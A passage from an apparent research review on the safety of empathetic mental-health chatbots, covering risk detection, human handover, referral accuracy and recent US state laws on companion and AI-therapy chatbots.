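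SAGE offers some support for using explicit risk categories, but its tests measured strategies and replies, not how many people in danger it detected. The other studies here describe ways to test a risk check, but they do not show that adding one to a COMET-based system prevents harm. Developers would have to measure missed cases and false alarms in conversations with users who are in danger and users who are not, including indirect messages like the one about the dog.

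If the user may be in danger, the system should hand the conversation to a trained person. That person must be available and needs to see what the user wrote as well as the system's summary. In the example above, staff would have to answer about 59 alarms for every 1,000 users. A service without staff can only refer people elsewhere, which is less reliable because the user has to make contact alone.

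Referral details should come from a checked list, not a language model. *TrustMH-Bench* rates highest the replies that include accurate local crisis lines, explain how to reach them and follow up. Hossain and colleagues' system gave one helpline number in its notes and a different one in its reply.

The evidence for keeping a person involved is limited, but stronger than the evidence for an emergency handover. An expert preferred SAGE's suggestions for volunteers, and in the study by Kearns, nurses and psychologists expressed empathy more accurately with a system's help, although their patients were scripted. Neither study measured whether users transferred from a chatbot reached a person in time. *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* recommends safety filters, replies that reflect uncertainty, and handover to professionals, but does not test any of them with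 DCC.

### Law and official guidance

Liao and colleagues report that high-profile cases linking companion chatbots to adolescent suicides have led regulators in several countries to examine the chatbots' effects on vulnerable users. In August 2025, the US state of Illinois banned companies from offering AI therapy to the public and barred licensed therapists from letting AI conduct therapeutic conversations or detect clients' emotions and mental states. Therapists may still use AI for administrative work. The ban on detecting emotions could cover a system that generates xReact inferences about a client, even if a therapist writes every reply.

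Laws regulating companion chatbots took effect in New York in November 2025 and in California in January 2026. Both require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services, and to tell users that they are not talking to a person. These duties depend on what a product does and how a company offers it, so using a knowledge graph would not exempt a chatbot. States are still changing their rules, so a developer would need to check the current text before releasing a chatbot.
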